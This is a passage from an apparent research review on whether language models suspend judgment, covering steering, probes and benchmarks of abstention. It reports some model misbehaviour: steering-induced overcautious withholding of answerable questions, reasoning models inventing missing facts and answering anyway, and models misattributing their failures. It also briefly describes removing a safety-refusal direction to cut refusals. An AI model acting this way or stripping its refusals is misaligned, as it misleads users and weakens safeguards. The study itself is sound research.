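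Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of these questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. The added vectors were at most about 6% as long as a typical hidden state, so the intervention probably didn't push the model far outside its normal range. Compared with the low-confidence extreme, Gemma answered an extra 59.5% of the questions at the high-confidence extreme and got roughly half of those right, while random guessing would get a quarter right. Steering towards low confidence therefore made it withhold answers it could have given.

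Steering might have affected abstention by lowering Gemma's confidence or by changing the rule that turns confidence into abstention. Kumaran and colleagues used a mediation analysis, which divides an effect among its possible causes, and attributed 67.1% of the effect to confidence and 26.2% to the rule.

This division is less informative than it looks. Gemma outputs the digit with the highest probability, so it abstains exactly when option 5 is more probable than every answer. The analysis measures a change in confidence as the change in the best answer's probability minus the change in the probability of abstaining. This equals the change in the margin that determines whether Gemma abstains.

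Suppose a vector does nothing except make the digit 5, the option for abstaining, more likely. Before steering, the best answer has a probability of 37% and abstaining has 25%, which were Gemma's averages. The vector raises abstaining to 45%. The four answers shrink in proportion, so the best one falls to about 27%, and Gemma abstains. The analysis would count this 30-point shift as a change in confidence, but the best answer still has 49% of the four answers' combined probability.

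The steering direction has a similar weakness. The best answer averaged 64% and abstaining 12% in the high-margin group, compared with 29% and 27% in the low-margin group, so Gemma was close to abstaining on the low-margin questions. The direction may therefore represent an inclination to abstain as well as low confidence. The researchers built it from phase 2 because they wanted to steer the states the model uses when it can abstain. Gemma's single-digit answers also don't show why it abstained, whereas steering along the separate knowledge and safety directions in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also affected the reasons models gave.

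Directions from hidden states recorded before the prompt mentions abstaining would avoid much of this problem. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, built two such directions for a newer model, Gemma 4 31B. One contrasts answers for which the model stated high and low confidence, and the other contrasts answers with high and low probabilities. Kumaran removed the part they shared from each direction, and steering along either remainder still changed how often the model abstained. This is better evidence that confidence causes abstention, and it suggests that more than one kind of confidence does.

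### Telling the model where the threshold is

In phase 4, the prompt stated a threshold between 0% and 100% and told the model to choose option 5 if its confidence was below that threshold. Option 5 now meant asking an all-knowing model for advice, which is closer to inquiry than giving no answer. But the model never received any advice, so the experiment doesn't show whether the state behind the request would end once the model had the answer.

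GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, and its phase 1 confidence still helped to predict which questions it would answer. It did not follow the instruction exactly. For a question with confidence c, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was approximately

1.80c − 97.6

When GPT-4o's confidence is 80%, it abstains half the time at a threshold of about 46%. A model that followed the instruction would answer at every threshold below 80%. Gemma hardly changed its behavior in response to the same prompt, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%.

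In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions when the threshold was 10%. With four options, the most likely one always has a probability of at least 25%, so a model applying a 10% threshold to its answer probabilities would never abstain.

Moon's own experiments tested 12 versions of small open models, with the threshold given as part of a scoring rule in the prompt. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. The models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt stated the probability that an answer was correct. Larger models may do better, but a high rate of abstention is poor evidence that a model is applying the threshold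 it was given.

A model can rank its answers well and still put the cutoff for abstaining in the wrong place. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked a small Qwen model which of two patches had the higher contrast, then told it to abstain unless its answer had at least a 60% chance of being right. Its first answers were right 92.2% of the time, so it should have kept most of them. Instead it abstained on 87.7% of trials, and 99.95% of the answers it kept were right. On 91.6% of trials, its choices agreed with an ideal rule that abstains where confidence is lowest, compared with about 78% expected if each had abstained on a random 87.7% of trials.

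These results support the threshold account's claim about confidence much better than its claim about the cutoff. When a model answers some questions and abstains on others, its confidence predicts well which ones it will answer. But the cutoff depends heavily on the model and the wording of the prompt.

Confidence predicts a model's behavior less well when the model can do more than choose an option. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) gave seven models trivia questions and a reliable search tool, and told them to search only if unsure. Most models searched more when their confidence was lower, but the relationship was moderate. It was close to zero for Llama when the researchers measured confidence from output probabilities, and for Mistral when they asked the model how confident it was. Low confidence would therefore not reliably pass the inquiry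 test.

### What confidence leaves unexplained

In phase 2, GPT-4o's confidence predicts its abstentions much better than difficulty does, but most of the variation remains unexplained. Confidence alone has a pseudo-R² of 0.106, and difficulty alone has 0.019. A pseudo-R² of 0 means a predictor does no better than giving every question the same chance of abstention, and 1 means it predicts every choice with certainty.

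GPT-4o always output the most probable token, so random choice cannot explain a low score. The gradual curve must therefore come mainly from differences between questions that phase 1 confidence does not capture.

One such difference may come from the phase 2 prompt, which warned that some questions might have no correct answer among the options, although all of them did. A model could therefore choose option 5 because it believes the other four options are wrong, not because it is neutral about which is right. Phase 1 confidence can't be used to detect this belief, because the probabilities of the four options add up to 1 however bad the options are. A model might put 90% on Michael Sugeno only because the other three names are even less plausible.

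A larger limitation for studying suspended judgment is that every question in the experiments had a known answer. The experiments covered questions whose answers a model might not know, but none that are unsolved, like P versus NP. If abstention depends only on confidence in the answer, as the threshold account holds, a model that is equally confident about P versus NP and the settled question of P versus EXPTIME should abstain equally often on both. This prediction could easily be false, and adding such matched pairs to phases 1 and 2 would test it.

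### Whether the richer state could be suspended judgment

Kumaran and colleagues also measured stated confidence in the four-phase study. They showed each model its phase 1 answer in a new prompt and asked it to choose one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These labels separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the calibrated probabilities did, but adding them helped predict abstention in all four models. For GPT-4o, predicting abstention from both kinds of confidence and the other predictors gave a pseudo-R² of 0.215.

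Kumaran and colleagues then trained probes on Gemma's hidden state just before it answered in phase 1. The probes explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in calibrated confidence, and much of the variation explained in each measure was independent of the other. They conclude that each measure reflects only part of a richer internal state. This is unsurprising for calibrated confidence, because the model computes output probabilities from its hidden states.

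A result in the supplement is more relevant to suspended judgment. The same hidden state predicted whether Gemma would abstain in phase 2 even after the researchers accounted for both kinds of confidence. The remaining signal scored 0.77, where 0.5 is chance, and 0.75 when they also accounted for the probabilities of all four options and their entropy. The prompt had not yet mentioned abstaining, so the signal can't be a response to the fifth option.

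This result comes close to passing the matched-confidence test. It could come from a signal that tracks whether Gemma treats a question as unsettled, whether any of the options looks right, or how easily new evidence would change the probabilities. The researchers leave open what the signal is. They describe the richer state as a representation of confidence with several dimensions, some tied to producing an answer and others to evaluating it, and make no claim about suspended judgment.

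Their wider conclusion is that abstention depends on this richer state as well as a threshold. That conclusion makes the threshold account harder to refute, because any yes-or-no decision can be described as a threshold on some internal quantity. The account rules out suspended judgment only if that quantity is the model's confidence that its answer is right.

The later study by Kumaran gives a reason to doubt that it is. Across four models, the part of stated confidence that answer probabilities did not explain still predicted abstention, with a median score of 0.64 on the same scale, but it did not separate right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.49. According to Kumaran, stated confidence mainly reflects "commit-readiness", the model's readiness to stand by an answer.

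Right after Gemma 4 gave an answer, a probe of its hidden state predicted whether the model would later commit to that answer or replace it with "I don't know", scoring 0.94. A probe for whether the answer was correct scored only 0.66, and the two probes' directions were almost at right angles. The questions fell into two groups along the commitment direction. The smaller group contained 15.7% of the questions, close to the 15.3% on which the model later abstained.

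If suspended judgment is a distinct attitude, one might expect two separate groups, since a middling credence would shade gradually into a high one. But a network could also produce two groups without any neutral attitude, by turning a graded signal into a yes-or-no decision early. The timing also counts against suspended judgment, because a probe for the later decision scored only 0.68 at the end of the question, before the model had answered. The state therefore seems to concern an answer the model has already given more than the question itself.

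Commit-readiness looks more like acceptance in Flamini's sense. In Kumaran's experiment, committing meant letting a user see the answer. A model could give an answer a high probability and still withhold it from the user, much as Flamini's detective keeps her belief about the politician but does not rely on it.

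## What happens when abstention is switched on or off

Low confidence is one cause of abstention, but a model may also decline by default and answer only when something familiar in the question switches the default off. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports such a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024.

The researchers describe the model in terms of features, which are patterns of activity that usually appear with one recognisable thing, such as mentions of Michael Jordan. To find features, they trained a more readable stand-in, with 30 million features, for part of the network. They traced which features led to an output in the stand-in, then checked their findings by strengthening or weakening those features in the original model.

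When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could not find a record of a sports figure with that name. The apology came from a group of "can't answer" features. This group is on by default because other features, active in almost any conversation between a user and the assistant, switch it on. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen it further. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers weakened the "can't answer" group or switched it off, and the model answered "Basketball".

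Strengthening the known-answer features in the Batkin question made the model name an apparently random sport, in one case chess. Weakening them in the Jordan question sometimes made it output words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

When this mechanism misfires, the model can invent an answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Several known-answer features were active, though less strongly than for Jordan. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to switch off the default refusal, even though the model could not name one of his papers.

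Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Strengthening the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found related features with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large set. Some of the features indicate that a model can recall facts about an athlete or a film, and others that it can't. The autoencoders were trained on a model that had only been pretrained, but the features also affected how often the chat version declined to answer. This suggests that pretraining produces the recognition and post-training connects it to declining. Besides affecting how often the model declined, the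 features disrupted the parts of the network that normally carry facts about a person or thing to the end of the question.

### Whether the default is an attitude

The "can't answer" features are active by default and recognition suppresses them, so they look more like a lack of belief than an attitude. The brakes on many trains work in a similar way. Air pressure holds them off, so when they come on by themselves, this shows only that pressure is missing. The features are a real internal state, which a coffee cup doesn't have, but one would expect them to stay active in a model that merely has no belief.

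The best argument for calling Claude's default abstention an attitude comes from Jane Friedman's view that suspending judgment can begin with a failed search of memory. The mechanism in Claude resembles that failed search, but nothing in the experiments corresponds to the next step in her account, which is putting the question on a mental to-do list.

The search also seems to be for a familiar subject rather than for an answer. In the Karpathy case, a familiar name was enough to weaken the default, although the question was about his papers. A person should suspend judgment when she has no answer to the question, even if she has heard of its subject.

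Recognition should also suppress the default abstention when a model is asked about a problem as familiar as P versus NP. If the model replies that nobody knows the answer, that reply probably has a different cause.

### Directions for different reasons

The default mechanism covers unfamiliar names, but a model can have other reasons to abstain. Itai and colleagues compared these reasons by computing separate directions for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests. Directions from their matched pairs of prompts had stronger effects than directions from unrelated collections.

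The researchers tested the directions on 128 new pairs of each kind. In the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, adding a direction made the model decline more prompts of the matching kind, including ones it should have answered, and subtracting it made the model decline fewer. Random directions of the same size had no systematic effect.

To measure how far two directions agree, the study uses their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The most effective directions gave these values:

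- 0.163 for ambiguity and missing knowledge;
- 0.190 for missing knowledge and harmful requests;
- 0.092 for ambiguity and harmful requests.

These correspond to angles of about 81°, 79° and 85°. Random directions in a 2,560-dimensional space usually have a similarity within 0.04 of zero, so the overlaps are larger than chance would give. They are still small, since even at a similarity of 0.19, less than 4% of either direction's squared length lies along the other (0.19² ≈ 0.036). Hidden states also vary much more along some directions than others, so even unrelated contrasts can overlap a little.

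Despite the small overlaps, steering one kind of abstention often affected the others. The ambiguity direction also changed how often the model abstained on invented people and things, but not how often it refused for safety. The other two directions each affected all three kinds. For example, when asked who wrote the national anthem of Pineworth, the model correctly replied that Pineworth isn't a real country. After the researchers subtracted the ambiguity direction, it named the novelist Stephen R. Donaldson.

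The most interesting example for suspended judgment is the question "When was the bill introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance?", which could refer to several bills. Without steering, the model confidently answered 1940. With the ambiguity direction added, the model wrote in its reasoning that there had been several pieces of legislation, and in its reply it asked which bill the user meant.

The model's reply was a request for exactly the information needed to settle the matter, which is better evidence of a state tied to inquiry than an apology would be. But this is a single example, and the automatic judge scored only whether the model abstained, not whether its questions made sense. Adding the direction also made the model abstain on clear questions.

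### Ambiguity in a single number

In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell ambiguous questions from clear ones, using the hidden states averaged over all the tokens in a question. The probes were 91% to 97% accurate. One number from the averaged state was enough for nearly the same accuracy in Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, and three were enough in Llama 3.1 8B.

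Changing only these numbers made the models abstain on 12% to 52% of ambiguous questions they had previously answered. Changing the whole hidden state raised this to between 54% and 93%. Because the models had originally answered all these questions, any change in abstention had to be an increase, even if the intervention had disturbed something unrelated to ambiguity.

The numbers may also reflect the length of a question rather than its ambiguity. The clear questions were usually ambiguous ones with words added. For example, "Who was the president in 1989?" became "Who was the president in 1989 in Russia?" According to *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), a few fixed positions in a hidden state hold extreme values, often only at the first token. Suppose one position has the value 1,000 at the first token and 0 at all the others. Its average across tokens is 125 for an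 eight-token question and 100 for a ten-token one, so this position alone would be enough to tell the two questions apart.

Position 2070, which Zhang and colleagues identify in Mistral, is also one of two extreme positions that the earlier study lists for one of its models. This may be a coincidence, and comparing ambiguous and clear questions of equal length would settle whether it is. Itai and colleagues' templates don't fully avoid the problem either, because they often create ambiguity by removing a word or phrase, such as "2006" from "the 2006 film *Casino Royale*", which also shortens the question.

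### One direction for three kinds of unanswerable question

In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction common to three kinds of unanswerable question: those whose answer is missing from a passage, maths problems that can't be solved, and questions with a false premise. They computed one direction for each kind from 500 examples, scaled all three to length 1, and found the single direction that overlaps most with them.

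In the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models studied, the three original directions had similarities of 0.24 to 0.57 with one another. The common direction accounted for 55% to 67% of their total squared length, compared with a third if the three were at right angles and all of it if they were identical.

Adding the common direction made the models abstain on between 78% and 100% of the answerable questions they had previously answered, compared with at most 12% for a random direction. On trivia questions from a dataset not used to find the direction, abstention rose to between 88% and 93%.

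Subtracting the common direction on unanswerable questions where the models had abstained reduced abstention from 100% to between 10% and 22%. Abstention was easy to disturb, since subtracting a random direction also reduced it, though only to between 58% and 80%.

Adding the direction even made the models "abstain" on 64% to 90% of short conversational openers, compared with 8% to 14% without it. Llama responded to "Hey man, what's up?" by saying that there was no previous conversation or context. Small talk like this leaves nothing to suspend judgment about, so the direction seems to make the model withhold an ordinary response. Lim and colleagues likewise suggest that the direction may capture withholding in general.

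### Replies that deny there is an answer

Many of the steered replies took a position instead of staying neutral. In one test, the researchers asked who famously had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony (Cleopatra). When they added the common direction, Qwen replied that the answer was "no one" and that the question had a false premise, while Gemma replied that it was a trick question and that neither man had children.

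Someone who believes there was no such woman has settled the question by rejecting its premise, as with Jefferson's Ferrari. The steering therefore sometimes replaced a correct answer with a false denial, which is no closer to neutrality than a wrong name.

The judge in this study counted such denials as abstention, along with admissions of ignorance. This affects Qwen's results most. Across the three main datasets, Qwen was counted as abstaining on 88% of questions, but on 60% of all questions it both abstained and gave some kind of answer, such as "no one". Of these 180 mixed replies, 173 rejected the question's premise, so about two-thirds of Qwen's counted abstentions were of this kind. Llama and Gemma usually gave no answer when they abstained, but some of those replies could still be denials.

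Llama's reply to a question about a passage raises a different problem. The passage says that a computer network called the vBNS installed an OC-48c link in February 1999, and the question asks what the network installed that year. The researchers steered Llama separately along each of the three original directions:

- The direction for missing evidence produced a denial that the text mentioned "the vBNS installing any OC-48c links in 1999".
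- The direction for unsolvable problems led to a complaint that the question was too vague.
- The direction for false premises led to the suggestion that the network did not exist.

The first reply contains the correct answer, so the information in the passage still affected the output and the steering had not simply erased it. The steering changed what the model said about the answer but did not make the model undecided about the question.

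### How abstention relates to safety refusal

If the common direction represented neutrality, it should be largely unrelated to safety refusals, since a model can refuse for safety reasons without any doubt about the answer. Four studies compare directions for abstention and safety refusal, and their results differ widely.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* uses 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In each set, one prompt concerns something invented or unsupported, another asks for something that would be unsafe or violate someone's privacy, and the other two are similar prompts that a model should answer. One template asks how to find someone's phone number. The directions for knowledge-based and safety-based refusals had similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were closest.

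Aaliyan (2026), in *Two Refusals or One?*, found almost no overlap between safety refusals and abstention due to missing knowledge. Removing the safety direction from Llama sharply reduced safety refusals, but the model still abstained on 88% of questions it lacked the knowledge to answer, up from 82%. The increase was not statistically significant.

| Study | Abstention direction computed from | Similarity to the safety direction |
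|---|---|---|
| Itai and colleagues | Ambiguous questions | 0.09 |
| Itai and colleagues | Invented people and things | 0.19 |
| Lim and colleagues | Three kinds of unanswerable question | 0.25 to 0.68 |
| *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis* | Invented or unsupported subjects | 0.70 to 0.79 |
| Aaliyan | Questions beyond the model's knowledge | 0.05 on average in Llama, at most 0.18 |

The choice of prompts is a more likely explanation for these differences than the choice of model. Three of the studies include a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and their figures for it are about 0.05, 0.25 and 0.79. For the highest figure, the researchers kept only sets in which every model declined the first two prompts and answered the other two. Both directions therefore run from prompts the models answered to prompts they declined, and this shared difference in behaviour could account for much of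 the overlap.

The same study found that the overlap is uneven. Probes trained to separate unsafe prompts from safe ones were 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge prompts, but probes trained on knowledge prompts were only 58% to 63% accurate on safety prompts, where guessing would give 50%.

The paper describes the process as "commit-then-specify". The shared part is strongest a quarter to halfway through the network, while the parts specific to knowledge or safety become clear only in the last layers. In the final layer, the shared direction makes words like "sorry" more likely and words like "yes" and "sure" less likely.

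Lim and colleagues also found that, at the same layer and strength, their common direction mostly produced replies about missing information or false premises, while the safety direction almost always produced the wording of a safety refusal. They warn that edits meant only to change abstention can also affect safety refusals.

### One shared state or several reasons

Two explanations could account for why different kinds of unanswerable question have overlapping directions. The questions may all put the model into one neutral state, which then leads to abstention. Or each kind may have its own internal signal, with all the signals making abstention more likely, so the model could abstain on every kind without being in the same state each time.

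A simple calculation shows that the second explanation could produce the geometry that Lim and colleagues found. Suppose each direction has length 1 and consists of two parts at right angles: a part of length 0.8 for its own reason, and a part of length 0.6 that only makes declining more likely. Let the three reasons also be at right angles to one another. Any two directions then have a similarity of

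0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

and the common direction accounts for

(1 + 2 × 0.36) / 3 ≈ 57%

of the total squared length. Both figures fall within the ranges that the researchers measured, although the three kinds of question share nothing in this example except an inclination to decline.

The calculation also suggests why steering along the common direction can produce denials. In this example, that direction is the average of the other three, scaled to length 1. It has a component of length about 0.79 for declining and one of length 0.35 for each reason, so adding it also adds some of the signal for a false premise. The real common direction is almost identical to the average of the original three, so it may contain a similar mixture.

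*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering a model along any of the directions for different kinds of refusal increases refusals in much the same way. The choice of direction mainly affects how the model refuses, for example by citing a policy, asking for clarification or saying that some context is missing. This is consistent with a shared tendency to withhold an answer, with separate signals for the reasons.

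The second explanation is more plausible on present evidence. The common direction affects small talk, often produces denials and partly overlaps with safety refusal, none of which one would expect from a neutral attitude towards a question. The signals for particular reasons look more promising, because steering along the ambiguity direction led to a sensible clarifying question, and the features for unfamiliar people and things interfere with the recall of facts. Suspended judgment could still be one of the reasons that lead to withholding.

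Experimenters could apply the use test by steering a model on the question about Caesar and Antony and then asking which country the woman ruled. A model neutral about her identity should not simply answer "Egypt".

### The missing comparison

None of these studies computes a direction by comparing open questions with settled ones. Their comparisons involve other reasons for not answering, and in several cases the best reply expresses a belief.

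| What is wrong with the question | Best reply | Is the reply neutral? |
|---|---|---|
| It has several readings | Ask which one the user means | Yes, about the meaning, though the answer to each reading may be known |
| It concerns an invented person or thing | Say that no such person or thing exists | No |
| It has a false premise | Correct the premise | No |
| A maths problem lacks a necessary quantity | Say that the answer can't be worked out | Yes, about the answer, though it also expresses a belief about the problem |
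| The passage lacks the answer | Say that the passage doesn't give it | Possibly, if the model has no answer from elsewhere |
| The model recalls nothing about a real person | Admit ignorance or search | Possibly, but it may be mere non-belief |

Lim and colleagues tested their common direction on 50 subjective questions, and the models abstained on 92% to 98% of them. But this direction also makes models withhold replies to greetings, so it would have this effect whether or not the models represent the questions as open.

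Experimenters could make the missing comparison with the method of Itai and colleagues. They could compute a direction from settled questions to open ones, using matched pairs such as P versus EXPTIME, which is settled, and P versus NP, which is open. Adding this direction to the question about EXPTIME should make the model reply that the answer is probably no but that nobody has proved it. An apology or a denial that EXPTIME exists would show that the direction represents something other than whether a question is open.

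## How models behave with questions they cannot settle

If a language model suspends judgment in Jane Friedman's sense, it should respond differently to open questions and settled ones, and look for missing information when it can. Whether it says "I don't know" should also depend on whether it knows.

### Recognising questions that nobody can answer

An early test of this is a small task called Known Unknowns in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Its questions include some about future events and unsolved problems. SelfAware followed in 2023 and KUQ in 2024. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 datasets, among them KUQ and the BIG-Bench task, into a benchmark with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They group the questions by why a model should abstain:

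- nobody has an agreed answer, and more detail would not help;
- the question has a false premise, as in "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?";
- the answer may have changed since the model's training;
- the answer depends on personal opinion;
- the context lacks something necessary, such as a quantity in a maths problem;
- the user's meaning is unclear, for example because the question doesn't say which country it is about.

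The tested models did well only on the first kind. Some were almost perfect on the BIG-Bench task, but they hardly ever abstained on medical questions that lacked the patient's details. Size made little difference. Versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained on an average of 66%, 64% and 68% of the unanswerable questions in each dataset.

*Abstention on AbstentionBench BB Known Unk*, a page on the leaderboard site Wizwand, lists May 2026 results for newer models on the BIG-Bench task. The site's pages *Abstention on AbstentionBench QAQA*, *Abstention on AbstentionBench UMWP* and *Abstention on AbstentionBench FreshQA* cover other datasets. The results apparently come from *TIAR* (2026), a paper on training models to abstain. All three developers have since released stronger models. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained.

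| Why the model should abstain | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer (BIG-Bench) | 100% | 95.7% | 82.6% |
| False premise (QAQA) | 55.6% | 59.3% | 66.7% |
| Maths problem lacks information (UMWP) | 62.3% | 67.9% | 62.3% |
| Answer has changed since training (FreshQA) | 73.2% | 35.7% | 19.6% |

The samples seem to be small. The scores in the first row are all multiples of 1/23, which suggests that GPT-5.2 missed one question out of 23 and Gemini 3 missed four. The scores for false premises fit a sample of 27, so the gap between Claude and Gemini there is only three questions.

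The differences in the last row are too large to be due to chance, but the dates used to label the questions may explain some of them. Kirichenko and colleagues counted a FreshQA question as unanswerable if its answer changed between October and December 2024. If the later evaluation kept those dates, a model trained in 2025 could have given the new answer and been marked as failing. Gemini 3 abstained least on this dataset and was also the most accurate.

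The second row does not measure neutrality, because the benchmark counts "Leopards don't have wings" as abstention even though it expresses a belief. Many of the steered replies that Lim and colleagues collected also express beliefs.

### Open questions and the model's own limits

A model could get these high scores on questions with unknown answers by representing the questions as open, by abstaining whenever its confidence is low, or by having learned which kinds of question usually get the reply that nobody knows.

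*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that low confidence explains why models abstain. It divides the questions in SelfAware into those a model answers correctly, those it answers wrongly, and those that have no answer. Confidence was higher for the first group than for the other two, but it hardly separated wrong answers from unanswerable questions. The pattern held in five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. It also held for questions with false assumptions in CREPE, where the answerable and unanswerable questions come from the same source and period. If confidence alone determined when models abstain, they should abstain about equally often on obscure facts they get wrong and on questions nobody can answer.

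In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models more than 3,500 questions. For each one, a model could answer or choose one of two labels, "data uncertain" or "model uncertain". "Data uncertain" is correct when the question is ambiguous or lacks information, and "model uncertain" is correct when the question is answerable but the model would get it wrong.

Suppose a model applies "model uncertain" to a share r of the answerable questions it fails on, and wrongly applies it to a share f of the flawed questions. Its score for recognising its own limits then simplifies to

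2r / (1 + r + f)

On questions that need a lot of factual knowledge, Qwen3-8B without its reasoning mode scored 0.04. Since f lies between 0 and 1, r must be between about 2% and 4%. The model answered only 5.4% of the answerable questions correctly, yet it attributed almost none of its failures to its own limits. Its score for recognising flawed questions, calculated the same way, was 0.70. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.29 and 0.72 on the same two measures. The gap was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 0.67 and 0.74.

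Several models treat unanswerable questions very differently from questions that are too hard for them, and low confidence does not explain the difference. But the flawed and the answerable questions came from different datasets, so a model could choose the right label from a question's style. Kamiński and colleagues had the same problem with their probes.

None of the labels fits P versus NP well either. The question is well defined, which suggests "model uncertain", but nobody else has answered it either. Ren and colleagues count SelfAware's unanswerable questions as "data uncertain", regardless of why nobody can answer them. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out a different gap in AbstentionBench, which divides questions only into answerable and unanswerable. A very hard maths problem therefore counts as answerable even for a model that has no chance of solving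 it.

A list of unsolved problems also goes out of date. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) includes 110 research questions that were still open at the start of 2026 and now have solutions. Of these, 85 have an independently checked Lean proof or an object, such as a counterexample, that a computer can verify exactly. A benchmark that still listed the 110 questions as unsolved would penalise a model for answering them correctly.

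The collection also has 90 open questions. Experimenters could use these as controls and run the experiment proposed for the Riemann hypothesis on all 110 solved problems, so that a single memorised reply would matter much less.

### Reasoning models that answer anyway

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, with the models from which developers had built them. The reasoning models abstained less often on unanswerable questions. DeepSeek R1 Distill abstained on an average of 46% of these questions, compared with 66% for Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 abstained on an average of 43%, compared with 71% for Qwen 2.5 32B. One might expect the opposite from Guilielmo's account, in which suspended judgment comes from examining a question. Both reasoning models were more accurate on questions that have answers.

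The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but not in their final answers. In several cases, they invented the missing information. Letting s1.1 reason for longer improved its accuracy, but its abstention rate stayed the same or fell. Reasoning models don't always abstain less, though. OpenAI's o1 had an average abstention rate of 66%, about the same as Llama 3.3's.

Ren and colleagues found a more extreme case on maths problems. The version of Qwen3-235B without a reasoning mode scored 0.85 for recognising its own limits, while the reasoning version scored 0 because it never correctly labelled a failure as its own. The researchers suggest that training for reasoning teaches a model to expect a solution, so when it finds none, it attributes the failure to the question.

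Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, studied how models reason about maths problems made unsolvable, for example by deleting a quantity or adding an unrealistic condition. They told the models to write "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, but the five models abstained on only 17% to 54% of these problems.

The models failed either by making up the missing information or by repeating the same reasoning until they ran out of tokens. In a problem about buying an appliance through a television advertisement, the model assumed a $9.99 handling charge that the problem never mentioned, and gave 6 as its final answer. Another problem asked for the value of an expression with an undefined operation ⊗. The model repeatedly noted that the operation was undefined but kept trying to work out what it might be until it ran out of tokens.

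The researchers then interrupted the failed attempts and told the model to answer at once. In more than half of the circular cases, the model could correctly abstain at some point. When the researchers asked it to explain why the problem was unanswerable, it often gave the right reason. But that request reveals that there is a flaw, so a good explanation shows only that the model can find the flaw after being told there is one.

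Probes provide evidence that doesn't depend on such a hint. Liu and colleagues trained them on hidden states from reasoning on 2,000 pairs of solvable and unsolvable problems. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and most were over 80% accurate by the end. By then, however, the model had often written that information was missing, so a probe could have just been detecting those words.

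Because the models gave "I don't know" a lower probability in the failed attempts than in the successful ones, the paper concludes that they recognise the flaw but lack the confidence to act on it. However, that difference is to be expected, since the failed attempts did not end in "I don't know". When the researchers monitored the signal and nudged the model towards abstaining, abstention rose to between 61% and 78%, which is a better sign that the information is usable.

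This counts against the idea that the signal is suspended judgment. A person who suspends judgment on how much a buyer saves doesn't then say the buyer saves $6. On Flamini's account, such a person wouldn't even use that figure as a premise. The signal looks more like information about the problem that sometimes affects the answer.

### Finding out what is missing

A model that notices a gap may still not know how to fill it. Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, tested this with problems that lack exactly one piece of information. In their simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has now. Write x₀ for the number she started with, x₁ for the number she ate and y for the number left. Then

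y = x₀ − x₁, with x₁ = 1

The model chooses from a list of possible questions. The right one is how many eggs Janet had at first. Asking how many she ate would be pointless, since that number is already in the problem.

Models such as GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose a correct variable to ask about in over 80% of school maths problems, but in only 40% to 50% of logic and planning problems. Part of this difference comes from the number of options, which averages 3.5 in the maths problems, 38 in the logic problems and 46 in the planning problems. Someone who guessed without repeating a choice would need about six tries on a typical logic problem and 18 on a typical planning problem, so the models did much better than chance on both.

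The models often failed to choose the right question to ask when a problem lacked information, even if they could solve the complete version. The ability to notice that information was missing correlated with the ability to choose the right question, but the strength of the correlation varied by type of problem. In planning problems, where the models had to arrange blocks without knowing exactly how the blocks were stacked, they rarely chose "not sure" even when it was an option.

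Success in QuestBench would not show that a model is inquiring in Friedman's sense. An ordinary program could solve these problems by starting from the unknown quantity and working backwards through the equations. The model also doesn't have to decide to ask anything, because choosing a question is the assigned task. The failures are more informative, since a model that can't identify which fact would settle a question can't investigate it efficiently, whatever its attitude toward the question.

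In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) stopped a model partway through a maths problem, had it write questions for a "teacher", and recorded its hidden state before and after each question. They trained a probe to predict from the two states, before the teacher replied, how often the model would end up with the right answer. The probe worked better with both states than with either alone, so writing the question changed the hidden state in a way that carried information about how the attempt was going.

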